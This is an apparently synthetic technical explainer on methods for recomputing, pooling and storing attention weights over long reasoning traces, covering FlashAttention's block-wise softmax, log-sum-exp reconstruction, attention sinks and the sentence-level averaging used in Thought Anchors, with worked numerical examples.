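# Practical methods for analysing attention over very long reasoning traces

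## Why attention over a long trace cannot simply be saved

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. A trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, which are usually words or parts of words. For every token, the model computes attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, examine these weights to find out which parts of a trace the later parts draw on. They can save and inspect every weight for a short trace. But the number of weights grows with the square of the trace's length, so a long trace has too many to save, and researchers have to recompute, prune, average or sum them instead.

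Reasoning traces range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) analysed traces that averaged 4,208 tokens. *TRACE* (2026) lists mean lengths from 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for QwQ-32B. Traces for contest mathematics can be much longer. DeepSeek said its updated R1 model averaged 23,000 tokens per question on the AIME 2025 test, up from 12,000 for the earlier version, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3*. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) set an output limit of 75,000 tokens for smaller models from the R1 family.

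### From queries and keys to weights

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, parallel attention computations that each have their own weight matrix over pairs of tokens. Within one head every token has three vectors, or lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To find out how much token *j* contributes to token *i*, the head takes the dot product of the query of *i* and the key of *j* and divides it by the square root of *d*, the length of those vectors. The result is the attention logit. The softmax function then turns the logits for token *i* into positive shares that sum to one, and these shares are the attention weights:

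$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \ \text{for } j > i$$

The causal mask is the condition that *j* may not exceed *i*. A model generates text from left to right, so no token can receive information from text that comes after it. The head's output for token *i* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

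Take the four-token text "So x is even", with vectors of length 4. If the query of "even" is (2, 0, 1, 1) and the key of "So" is (1, 3, 1, 1), their dot product is 4, and dividing by √4 gives a logit of 2. Suppose that the logits of "even" with "x", with "is" and with itself are 1, 0 and 1. The four exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 2.72, which add up to 13.83, so the weight on "So" is 7.39/13.83, or 0.53. With invented logits for the other tokens as well, the whole matrix might look like this:

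| Attention from ↓ to → | So | x | is | even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| is | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0 |
| even | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

For a text of four tokens, ten of the sixteen entries in the attention matrix hold a weight, and the mask sets the other six to zero. A text of *T* tokens has *T*(*T* + 1)/2 weights, which is about half of *T*² when *T* is large.

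### What an analyst looks for in the matrix

A row of the matrix shows how one token distributes its attention over the text before it, and a column shows how much attention one token receives from each later token. In the example, "is" places two thirds of its attention on "x". In a trace of thousands of tokens, an analyst hopes to find similar links between sentences, such as whether the sentence that states the answer draws on the plan at the start or on a calculation halfway through. Bogdan and colleagues started from the hypothesis that important sentences receive more attention from later ones, and that particular heads are responsible. This is a reason to keep the heads separate, since averaging over all of them could hide a pattern that only a few show.

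Attention weights are evidence of a possible route for information, but Bogdan and colleagues themselves caution that they do not establish causation. One reason is that the output in the attention formula also depends on the value vectors, so a large weight on a token with a very small value vector changes little. Each transformer layer also has a feed-forward network that processes every token separately, and the attention weights do not record this processing.

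A more immediate problem in reading these matrices is the attention sink, a token, often the first, that receives large attention weights regardless of its content. In the example, "So" is the sink, with an average weight of 0.50 from the three later tokens. In real models, the first token sometimes receives 20 to 50% of all attention, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently receives the maximum attention in 98% of heads.

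The usual explanation for attention sinks is that softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. The surplus has to go somewhere, and the first token is always present in the same place. The causal mask also favours the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that every later token can attend to it, while attention never updates its own representation. However, a sink can sit at any position, and its strength varies from head to head. *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. It remains unclear whether the attention a sink collects is merely surplus. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that treats the sink as a way of doing nothing, and newer work that argues it encodes global information and shapes the output.

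Formal definitions of a sink also depend on trace length. Under the survey's criterion, a token is a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the mean total over all tokens multiplied by a threshold, for example 1,000. Since every row sums to one, that mean is 1. A sink must therefore receive a total of about 1,000, which is an average weight of 24% in a trace of 4,208 tokens but 3% in one of 32,768. The same head could fail the test on a short trace and pass it on a long one.

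### The size of the full set

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model in the main experiments of Bogdan and colleagues, is a convenient example for estimating how much data attention over a long trace produces. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on samples generated by the much larger R1. It has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each, and each head produces one attention matrix, so a single text yields 1,920 matrices. A realistic length for a long trace is 32,768 tokens, the maximum generation length DeepSeek set in its own evaluations. The calculations here leave out the few tokens added by the question before the trace.

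One head's matrix then has 32,768² entries, or about a billion. At 2 bytes per weight, it occupies 2 GiB (a gibibyte is 2³⁰ bytes). All 1,920 matrices occupy 3.75 TiB, or 4.12 TB in decimal units. Keeping only the causal triangle halves this to about 1.9 TiB. Using fewer than 2 bytes per weight would save more space, but precision is already limited at 2 bytes. If a token spread its attention equally over 32,768 tokens, each weight would be about 0.00003, and float16, one of the two common 2-byte formats, begins to lose precision below about 0.00006.

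The model also keeps a record of its own while it writes, the key-value cache, which holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the model does not have to compute them again for each new one. This record is far smaller. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 40 query heads but only 8 key-value heads for the 14B model, an arrangement that engineers call grouped-query attention, in which five query heads share one set of keys and values. The page Vultr's *DeepSeek R1 Dist­ill Qwen 14B* gives a hidden size of 5,120 for the distilled model, and dividing by 40 heads leaves 128 numbers per key or value. Each token therefore adds

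2 (a key and a value) × 48 layers × 8 heads × 128 = 98,304 numbers,

or 192 KiB at 2 bytes each. Over 32,768 tokens that comes to exactly 6 GiB, one 640th of the full set of weights. The same multiplication reproduces the 81,920 numbers per token that *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists for the related Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers.

Sharing keys between query heads does not reduce the number of attention weights, because each query head still has its own queries and softmax. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) confirms in a note that the attention tensors software returns for such models hold one distribution per query head. The correct count is therefore 40 heads per layer, not 8.

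The cache grows in proportion to the length of the trace and the weights grow with its square, so the gap widens as traces lengthen. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, in decimal units and with full square matrices:

| Tokens | One head | All 1,920 heads | Key-value cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,208 | 35 MB | 68 GB | 0.8 GB |
| 23,000 | 1.06 GB | 2.03 TB | 4.5 GB |
| 32,768 | 2.15 GB | 4.12 TB | 6.4 GB |
| 75,000 | 11.25 GB | 21.6 TB | 14.7 GB |
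| 100,000 | 20 GB | 38.4 TB | 19.7 GB |

At the average trace length in *Thought Anchors*, the complete set of attention weights would fit on an ordinary laptop's drive. Saving them becomes difficult when traces are five or more times as long.

At 100,000 tokens, one attention matrix takes 20 GB, according to *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025). Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, has 34 layers with 8 heads each by the paper's count, so saving all 272 matrices would take 5.44 TB. *Stream* gives the total as 3.84 TB, which would be right for 192 matrices. The 5.44 TB is an upper limit, because *Stream* lists Gemma 3 among the models with sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to a fixed stretch of recent text. Most of the matrix is zero wherever such a window applies.

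Averaging over sentences shrinks each matrix by roughly the square of the average sentence length in tokens. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144.2 sentences of about 29 tokens each, which gives a factor of 29², or 841. At that sentence length, 32,768 tokens make about 1,130 sentences, and a matrix with one number for each pair of sentences has 1.28 million entries. All 1,920 heads together then need about 4.9 GB, less than the key-value cache. This total depends heavily on how a model writes. In one of the experiments in *TRACE*, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,903 tokens and 197 sentences, about 20 tokens per sentence, which would raise the total to 10.5 GB. QwQ-32B, with 5,199 tokens in 40 sentences, averaged 130 tokens per sentence, which would lower it to 0.24 GB. These two counts come from a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so they are only roughly comparable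 with the 29.

### Memory, storage and compute

A pooled matrix is small, but producing it requires computing the full attention weights before averaging them. The analysis has three separate requirements: peak GPU memory while the model processes the text, storage for the results, and computation. A method can reduce one and leave the others unchanged.

A naive attempt fails because its peak memory use is too high. Researchers usually run the model over the whole finished trace in a single pass. Software that exposes the attention weights uses the "eager" code path, which writes the full query-by-key matrix to memory, as *Linear Scaling Video VLMs for Long Video Understanding* (2026) explains. If the program keeps every layer's matrices until the end of the pass, it needs 3.75 TiB of GPU memory, but an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, has only 80 GB.

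The analyst can work one layer at a time, computing the layer's 40 attention matrices, copying them to disk and deleting them from the GPU before starting the next. This cuts peak memory for the attention weights by a factor of 48, to 80 GiB, which at this length is still slightly more than the H100 holds. The model's parameters take another 29 GB, so in practice the analyst has to split each layer further, by head or by block of queries. With enough splitting, peak memory is no longer a problem.

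Each trace still takes up 3.75 TiB on disk. A study of twenty traces, the number in *Thought Anchors*, would fill 82 TB at this length. A drive that writes 5 GB per second would need about 14 minutes per trace, and reading the data back for a new question would take about as long. Capturing the weights while the model is writing does not avoid the problem. Each new token adds only one row per head, at most 126 MB for all 1,920 heads, but by the end of the trace those rows form a causal triangle of 1.9 TiB. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) captured weights this way, but kept only the attention from text to image and averaged it at the end of each reasoning step. The paper describes full storage as a burden from about 2,000 tokens.

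Going layer by layer does not reduce the computation either, because every query must still be compared with every earlier key. At 32,768 tokens, one head's logits take about 2 × 128 × 2³⁰ operations, and all the heads together take 5.3 × 10¹⁴, or half that if the program skips the masked pairs. The rest of the pass takes more, about 8.6 × 10¹⁴, by the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token and the 13.1 billion non-embedding parameters on Qwen's model card. At 100,000 tokens the two are about equal, even with the masked pairs skipped, and beyond that attention takes more. Storage can grow more slowly than computation, though. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for attribution (assigning each earlier token a share of the responsibility for an output), needs storage that grows only linearly with the length of the trace, although its attention computation still grows quadratically.

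Ordinary inference software avoids storing the full matrix of attention weights in memory by using fused kernels, which are GPU programs that compute the attention output in one pass. The best known is FlashAttention, which is the default in current language-model software, according to *GatedFWA* (2025). Such software therefore cannot return the weights, so an analyst who wants them has to recompute them.

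## Recomputing attention weights block by block

Training software routinely recomputes attention weights. When training uses the weights a second time, the fused kernel introduced in *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) rebuilds them in small blocks and discards each block after use. An analyst can do the same with a finished reasoning trace, rebuilding one block of weights, adding it to a summary and deleting it before starting the next.

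### Splitting attention into blocks

A GPU has a large main memory and, beside each of its processors, a much smaller and faster one. Dao and colleagues report that NVIDIA's A100 has 40 to 80 GB of main memory with a bandwidth of 1.5 to 2.0 TB per second, and 192 KB of on-chip memory for each of 108 processors, with an estimated bandwidth of 19 TB per second. Standard attention writes the logits to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to multiply them by the values. These transfers usually take longer than the arithmetic.

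FlashAttention instead splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit into on-chip memory, a technique called tiling. The faster *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) typically uses blocks of 64 or 128 tokens. It keeps one block of queries on the chip and goes through the keys and values block by block. For each pair of blocks, it computes the logits, updates the output and discards the logits. The method involves no approximation. Its memory use grows only linearly with the length of the text, but its computation remains quadratic (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026).

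### The running softmax

Every softmax weight in a row depends on the same denominator, which the kernel cannot compute until it has processed the last key. It therefore keeps three running quantities for each query, covering the keys processed so far: *m*, the largest logit; ℓ, the sum of the exponentials; and *o*, the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its exponential. The kernel subtracts *m* from every logit before taking the exponential. This prevents overflow, which in 32-bit numbers begins at logits of about 89, and leaves the weights unchanged because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

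When a new block of keys contains a larger logit, the old sums refer to the wrong maximum. The kernel corrects them with a single multiplication and then adds the new terms. With *s* for the logits of the new block and *v* for its values, the update is

$$m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}\,o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}\,v_j$$

After the last block, dividing *o* by ℓ gives the attention output.

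Suppose a query has logits 2, 1 and 0 with three keys, whose values are the scalars 4, 1 and 2. The order of the blocks does not affect the result, so we can have the kernel process the block with logits 1 and 0 first, then the block with logit 2.

| Step | *m* | ℓ | *o* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process logits 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 + 0.368 = 1.368 | 1 × 1 + 0.368 × 2 = 1.736 |
| Rescale to the new maximum (× 0.368) | 2 | 0.503 | 0.639 |
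| Add logit 2 | 2 | 0.503 + 1 = 1.503 | 0.639 + 4 = 4.639 |

The output is 4.639/1.503 ≈ 3.086. An ordinary softmax over all three logits gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and therefore the same output, 0.665 × 4 + 0.245 × 1 + 0.090 × 2 ≈ 3.086.

The pseudocode in *FlashAttention-2* inverts the correction factor for the output, so code that follows it would multiply 1.736 by 2.718 instead of 0.368 in the example. The formula in the original *FlashAttention* paper is correct.

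### Rebuilding a weight from one saved number

Training has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to improve them. The backward pass needs the attention weights again. Rather than store them, Dao's kernel saves one number per query from the forward pass, the log-sum-exp:

$$L = m + \log \ell = \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

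Since exp(*L*) is the full softmax denominator, each weight follows from its own logit:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{L_i}} = e^{s_{ij} - L_i}$$

In the example, *L* is 2 + log 1.503, or 2.408. The three weights are exp(2 − 2.408) = 0.665, exp(1 − 2.408) = 0.245 and exp(0 − 2.408) = 0.090. The kernel can compute the 0.245 from just the query, one key and *L*, so it can rebuild any block of the matrix without computing the others.

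R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 heads, and each head has one *L* per token. A trace of 32,768 tokens therefore has 63 million values of *L*, which take up 252 MB in float32 (4 bytes each).

Recomputing the logits adds arithmetic but saves time overall. Dao and colleagues measured a forward and backward pass through the attention of GPT-2 medium at 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention used 75.2 billion operations, compared with 66.6 billion for standard attention, but it moved 4.4 GB to and from main memory instead of 40.3 GB and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. An analyst who would otherwise have to write terabytes to disk has even more reason to recompute.

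### The procedure for a finished trace

Once a trace is complete, the model can process the question and the whole trace in a single forward pass. During this pass, the analyst intercepts the queries and keys in each layer, lets the fused kernel compute the output as usual, and then computes the weights separately for one block of query rows at a time. In pseudocode, for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and a text of *T* tokens:

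```
for each layer:
    Q, K, V = queries, keys and values after position encoding
    output  = fused_attention(Q, K, V)      # the forward pass continues with this
    for each query head h:
        g = h // 5                          # five query heads share one key head
        for r0 in 0, 256, 512, ... below T:
            r1 = min(r0 + 256, T)
            S  = float32(Q[h, r0:r1]) @ float32(K[g, 0:r1]).T / sqrt(128)
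            S[i, j] = -infinity where j > r0 + i        # causal mask
            W  = softmax of each row of S   # or exp(S - L), if L is available
            pooled[h] += sum of W over each pair of sentences
            discard S and W
    save pooled for this layer
```

Each block in this loop contains complete rows, with every key that its queries can attend to, so an ordinary softmax gives the right weights without *L*. The saved *L* is useful for computing only part of a row. For example, an analyst who only wants to know how strongly the final answer attends to one early sentence can use *L* to compute just the weights from the answer's tokens to that sentence's tokens.

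The recomputation must use queries and keys taken after position encoding. Most current models use rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, so that the logit for two tokens depends on the distance between them. Vectors taken before the rotation would give logits that lack this positional information.

The scaling by the square root of *d* must be applied exactly once. Published pseudocode is a poor guide to this because Dao omits the scaling for clarity, while *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025), which analyses FlashAttention in training, applies it to the queries beforehand.

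A sentence can begin in one block of rows and end in the next, so the loop collects sums and leaves any division by the number of token pairs until the end. (A later section discusses how sums, means and maxima can lead to different conclusions.) Since each sentence is an unbroken run of tokens, the program can add up each run directly, with only one addition per weight. Multiplying *W* by a matrix that assigns tokens to sentences would give the same sums, but with 1,130 sentences it takes about nine times as many operations as computing the logits.

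A block of 256 rows by 32,768 keys takes 32 MiB of memory in float32, or 64 MiB for *S* and *W* together. Processing all 40 heads of a layer at once would raise this to 2.5 GiB, and the layer's queries and keys add 384 MiB. All of this fits on an 80 GB GPU alongside the model's 29 GB of parameters. The analyst can also save about 10 GB by switching off the model's last step, which scores every word in the vocabulary as a possible next token. Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 entries, each score takes 2 bytes, and the scores aren't used in the analysis.

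Recomputing the logits takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations if the program skips the keys after each block. The ordinary forward pass takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵, so the analysis adds roughly a fifth to the arithmetic. By Dao's figures, an A100 reaches at most 19.5 trillion float32 operations per second outside its specialised matrix units, so the logits would take at least 14 seconds. A simple program also moves each block through main memory about four times, which adds 8 seconds at 2 TB per second. Real programs run below these peak rates, but even at a fraction of them the analysis takes a minute or two, compared with about 14 minutes for writing the full matrices to disk. The analysis compares all pairs of tokens, unlike the approximate pruning of Rosser and colleagues.

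An analyst who expects to analyse the same trace many times can save the queries and keys instead of repeating the forward pass. The queries and keys for all 48 layers occupy 18 GiB, about a hundredth of the space needed for the causal triangle of weights.

To catch most mistakes in such a program, the analyst can multiply a few recomputed rows of weights by the values and compare the result with the fused kernel's output for the same queries. A missing mask, a doubled scaling factor or a wrong key head would cause a mismatch. Checking that the rows sum to one is not enough, because softmax rows sum to one even when the logits are wrong.

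### Pooling during the first pass

The loop above computes the logits twice, once inside the fused kernel and once for the analysis. A modified kernel can pool the weights while it computes the output, but then it has to correct the pooled values afterwards. In the worked example, the running denominator after the first block covers only the logits 1 and 0, so the two weights come out as 0.731 and 0.269 instead of their true values, 0.245 and 0.090. The true values can't be computed until the kernel has processed the last key, and by then it has discarded the logits. A second pass avoids the problem because it starts with the complete row or with the final *L*.

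*SeerAttention* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents a kernel that makes this correction. For each query and each block of 64 keys, the kernel stores the largest logit, *r*. After the last block, it converts every stored logit into a weight, exp(*r* − *m*)/ℓ, using the final *m* and ℓ. In the example, the stored logits would be 1 and 2, and the corrected weights 0.245 and 0.665. The kernel then takes the maximum over each block of 64 queries and returns the usual attention output along with a map containing one number for every 64-by-64 block. This map has 1/4,096 as many entries as the full matrix. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at 32,768 tokens, the maps for all heads would take about 1 GB at 2 bytes per entry. A kernel could produce sums instead of maxima in a similar way if it stored each block's sum of exponentials and the running maximum used to compute it.

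Gao and colleagues wrote the kernel to train a small add-on module that predicts which blocks of attention a model can skip. They trained the module for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general text in chunks of 64,000 tokens, not on reasoning traces, but their results show that pooling needs little extra memory. The pooling kernel's peak memory was similar to that of FlashAttention-2, while plain PyTorch ran out of memory above 4,000 tokens (8,000 according to another sentence in the paper).

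A follow-up, *SeerAttention-R* (2025), applies the approach to reasoning models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and three sizes of Qwen3. Its kernel pools over keys but keeps a separate row for every query, because a model processes one query at a time when writing a trace. The method then keeps only the largest value among the query heads that share a key head, and rescales each row to sum to one. At 32,768 tokens and with blocks of 64 keys, the resulting map would take 12.9 GB for the 14B model. The training data consisted of mathematical reasoning packed into sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, each of which can contain several shorter traces. In the evaluations, the models' traces on AIME contest problems averaged 11,000 to 18,000 tokens, and the longest reached the 32,768-token limit.

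*SeerAttention-R* also tested whether the pooled maps identify the keys that matter. Qwen3-14B solved problems while attending only to the blocks with the highest values in the map. When each query attended to 2,000 tokens, accuracy matched full attention on all the benchmarks. The block maxima evidently retain the links the model needs to reach correct answers, at least on mathematics and science questions.

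The maps have drawbacks for studying individual sentences. Their 64-token blocks cut across sentence boundaries. The version for reasoning models also merges the query heads in each group, which can hide a head with an unusual pattern. After the rescaling, the entries no longer give shares of the model's attention. An analyst who wants sentence-level results for every head would have to rewrite the kernel, but the slower second pass can use any boundaries.

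### What current software makes available

PyTorch, the library most open-weight models run on, includes FlexAttention, a function that lets users change the attention logits or the mask without writing GPU code. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.flex_attention* (2024), it returns the attention output and, on request, the log-sum-exp and the largest logit of each query. It does not return the weights, but an analyst who also has the queries and keys can rebuild any block of them using the log-sum-exp. The documentation describes FlexAttention as a prototype, and an earlier option for requesting the log-sum-exp is now deprecated, so code may need changes between versions. FlashAttention's Python interface can also return the log-sum-exp.

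The full procedure is easiest to implement in Hugging Face Transformers. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* page for version 5.12 explains that users can register their own attention function, which receives each layer's queries, keys and values and returns the output and, optionally, the weights. This function can call the fused kernel, run the loop over blocks, save the pooled sums and return only the output. In the library's code for Qwen models, the function receives the queries and keys after the rotation, and the keys still have their 8 heads.

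According to the same documentation, if users register an attention function without a mask function of the same name, Transformers passes no mask to the attention layers. Tokens can then attend to later tokens unless the custom function applies the causal mask itself. The program would run without an error and produce plausible but meaningless matrices.

Many researchers generate traces with vLLM, a program for running models quickly. According to the vLLM documentation, its standard attention layer takes the queries, keys and values, stores the keys and values in its cache, and returns only the output. Users can add a custom backend that runs the normal kernel, then copies the queries and reads the keys from the cache, but this takes more work than in the Transformers library.

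Another option is to save the hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, and later compute the queries and keys from them with the model's own parameters. vLLM can extract hidden states, which take up 268 MB for 8,000 tokens and four layers of Qwen3-8B in vLLM's own example. By the same formula, all 48 layers of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B would take up 16 GB at 32,768 tokens, slightly less than the queries and keys. It is usually simpler to generate the trace in vLLM, save its token ids and run the analysis in Transformers.

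### Rounding errors

If attention is spread evenly over 32,768 tokens, each token's weight is about 0.00003. At that size, float16 has already lost some precision, but its rounding error is still at most 0.1%. It rounds every weight below about 0.00000003, a thousandth of the even share, to zero. The other common 2-byte format, bfloat16, can represent much smaller numbers but keeps fewer digits, so its rounding error can reach 0.4% for weights of any size.

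Errors of this size hardly matter for a single weight, but they become serious when a program adds up many weights in a 2-byte format. If a token receives a weight of 1/32,768 from each of 32,768 later tokens, the total should be 1. A running total in float16 stops growing at 0.0625, because each new weight is then too small to change the rounded sum. In bfloat16 it stops at 0.0078. GPU libraries usually add in float32 within a single operation, but a program that stores its totals in a 2-byte array between blocks rounds them after every block, so the pooled sums should stay in float32 between blocks as well.

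The logits need the same care, because an error in a logit becomes a relative error in the weight. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding can shift a logit of 20 by up to 0.0625, which changes the weight by about 6%. Standard eager code can introduce this error. For example, *modeling qwen2 parscale*, the code of a model based on Qwen2, multiplies queries and keys in the model's own format, usually bfloat16, switches to float32 only for the softmax, and then converts the weights back. An analyst who checks a float32 loop against eager weights on a short text should therefore expect differences of several percent for some tokens, even if the loop is correct.

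Fused kernels also introduce numerical differences. PyTorch's FlexAttention has an optional setting that scales the queries and keys before multiplying them, which is slightly faster but can increase numerical error. FlashAttention-4, written for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, replaces the hardware's exponential function with a polynomial approximation, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

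*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) approximates the exponential in bfloat16, subtracts a fixed reference value instead of the running maximum, and saves the inverse of the denominator instead of *L*. For causal attention, the kernel takes the reference value from the first block and corrects it where necessary. An analyst can still recover the weights as exp(*s* − *c*) × *u*, where *c* is the reference value and *u* the saved inverse, but mistaking *u* for *L* would give meaningless results. Kernels also differ slightly in their logits, so rows that combine one kernel's log-sum-exp with logits from other code will not sum exactly to one. The difference between a row's sum and one is a useful measure of the mismatch.

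### Matching the original run

The re-run processes thousands of tokens at once, whereas the model originally wrote them one at a time. The two calculations are mathematically identical, but software often uses different kernels for them. The online guide *Flash Attention* describes a small Qwen model running in a browser that uses a fused kernel to read its prompt and separate, unfused steps to write new tokens. Different kernels add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last few digits of the result. These differences pass from layer to layer and can grow, but they cannot change the text because the re-run takes every token from the finished trace.

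Larger discrepancies arise if the original run used a compressed model or cache. In the same guide's example of an 8-bit format, rounding a set of sixteen numbers with one large outlier changed the fifteen small numbers by 11.5% on average. If the generating software compressed the parameters or the key-value cache in this way, the re-run should do the same. The analyst can check the match by saving each token's probability during generation and comparing it with the probability in the re-run. Small, scattered differences are normal, but a jump at a particular token suggests that the inputs differ from there on.

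Mistakes in preparing the text are more common than numerical problems. The analyst should save the token ids as well as the text, because a tokenizer may split the finished text differently from how the model generated it. For example, the model may have generated a long number as two tokens where the tokenizer would produce three. Every later token then shifts by one position, and the sentence boundaries no longer match the tokens.

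The input must also contain the original chat template, the fixed markers and instructions that software places around the user's question. Some templates delete the reasoning from finished answers because the next turn does not require it, so passing the complete exchange through one of them would remove the text the analyst wants to study. Another common mistake is to add the beginning-of-text marker twice, once through the template and once through the tokenizer. Because the first token often acts as an attention sink, a duplicate can change how attention divides between the sink and the rest of the trace.

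### Architectures that change the calculation

The procedure so far assumes that every head applies a softmax to all earlier tokens. This is not true of some layers in many open-weight reasoning models released since 2025.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) uses a sliding window of 128 tokens in every second layer. The softmax in these layers covers only the window, so the program must leave out all older keys. Including them would assign weight to tokens outside the window and make the weights inside it too small. The window also reduces the work, since at 32,768 tokens a head in these layers has about 1/128 as many weights as a head with full attention.

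The gpt-oss models also have a learned sink, an extra number *b* in each head that enters the softmax denominator without belonging to any token:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights on actual tokens then sum to less than one. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a sink logit *b* of 1, they are 0.534, 0.197 and 0.072, and the remaining 0.197 goes to the sink. A program that ignored *b* would return 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, each about a quarter too high. The error varies from row to row because a token whose logits are all low gives more of its attention to the sink. If the software adds the sink after the kernel has finished, the kernel's log-sum-exp *L* does not include it, and the analyst has to replace *L* with log(exp(*L*) + exp(*b*)).

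The full-size DeepSeek-R1 (2025) stores compressed keys. For every token, its cache holds one short vector that all heads share, together with a small part that encodes position. Each head has its own matrix for expanding the shared vector into a key. Fast inference code usually applies this matrix to the query instead, which gives the same logits without creating the individual keys in memory. Using the cached vectors directly as keys would give wrong attention weights. The analyst can instead expand the keys for one head at a time, or multiply the transformed queries with the cached vectors. vLLM handles compressed keys in a separate module from its standard attention layer, so a program that intercepts only the standard layer would not capture them.

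Models with sparse attention compute the softmax over only some of the earlier tokens. In MiniMax M3 (2026), which vLLM supports for inputs of up to a million tokens, the selection depends on the content. To recover the weights, the analyst has to record which tokens the model selected for each query and apply the same selection in the loop, because a softmax over all keys would give different weights.

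Linear-attention layers have no softmax weights to recover. They combine the tokens so far into a fixed-size state, update it with each new token, and compute their output from this state alone. In principle, an analyst can work backwards through the updates to find how much an earlier token contributes to a later output. But these contributions can be negative and do not sum to one, so they are not comparable with attention weights. *Flash Attention* describes a small Qwen model in which 18 of the 24 layers are linear-attention layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet. Only the other six have attention matrices, and analysing those six leaves out any information that the Gated DeltaNet layers carry between parts of the trace.

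## Averaging attention between sentences: Thought Anchors

The loop over blocks produces one sum of weights for each pair of sentences in each head. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, that gives 1,920 matrices per trace, too many to read. The attention analysis in *Thought Anchors* reduces them to a single score per sentence. Bogdan and colleagues first find the heads whose attention concentrates on a few earlier sentences, then measure how much attention each sentence receives from those heads. They use the term "thought anchors" for sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of the trace. They also search for these sentences with two interventions, regenerating the trace and blocking attention, which a later section covers.

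The figures below come from the 25 June 2025 version of the paper, whose abstract presents the three methods side by side. The team's revised abstract puts regeneration first and covers the attention heads in half a sentence, so anyone who cites the attention results should say which version they used.

### Twenty traces of moderate length

Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They picked ten problems that the model solved between 25 and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Problems of this difficulty suit the regeneration experiments, in which the answer has to be able to change, but the study therefore excludes problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.

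The twenty traces average 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences, about an eighth of the length of the 32,768-token example used so far. The 95% confidence interval for the mean, 3,479 to 4,937 tokens, implies a standard deviation of about 1,600, so few of the traces can have exceeded 7,500 tokens and none can have come near 32,768. All the results in this part of the study therefore come from traces much shorter than those for which storage is a serious problem.

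At this length, the 40 attention matrices of one layer take 1.4 GB, so ordinary software can average them one layer at a time. The resulting sentence matrices for all 1,920 heads take about 80 MB per trace. Longer traces are averaged the same way, except that the block-by-block loop has to compute the sums.

Bogdan and colleagues consider only the sentences before the model has settled on an answer. They define this as the point after which more than 98% of regenerated traces end in the same answer, and finding it requires up to 100 new traces from each sentence. An analyst who has only the attention weights can't apply the same cutoff, and would have to include any checking the model does after its answer is fixed.

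### From token weights to a score for each sentence

Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences as their unit because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several reasoning steps. For each head *h*, they average the weights over all pairs of tokens between a later sentence *a* and an earlier sentence *b*. If |*a*| and |*b*| are the numbers of tokens in the two sentences, the result is

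$$M^h_{ab} = \frac{1}{|a|\,|b|}\sum_{i \in a}\sum_{j \in b} A^h_{ij}$$

Suppose the four-token text from the first section consisted of two sentences, "So x" and "is even". The four weights from the second sentence to the first are 0.24, 0.67, 0.53 and 0.20, and their mean is 0.41. Multiplying the mean by the number of tokens in the first sentence, two, gives 0.82, the average share of attention that tokens in the second sentence give to the first. Because the mean is per token, a long sentence can receive a large share of the attention and still have a low mean.

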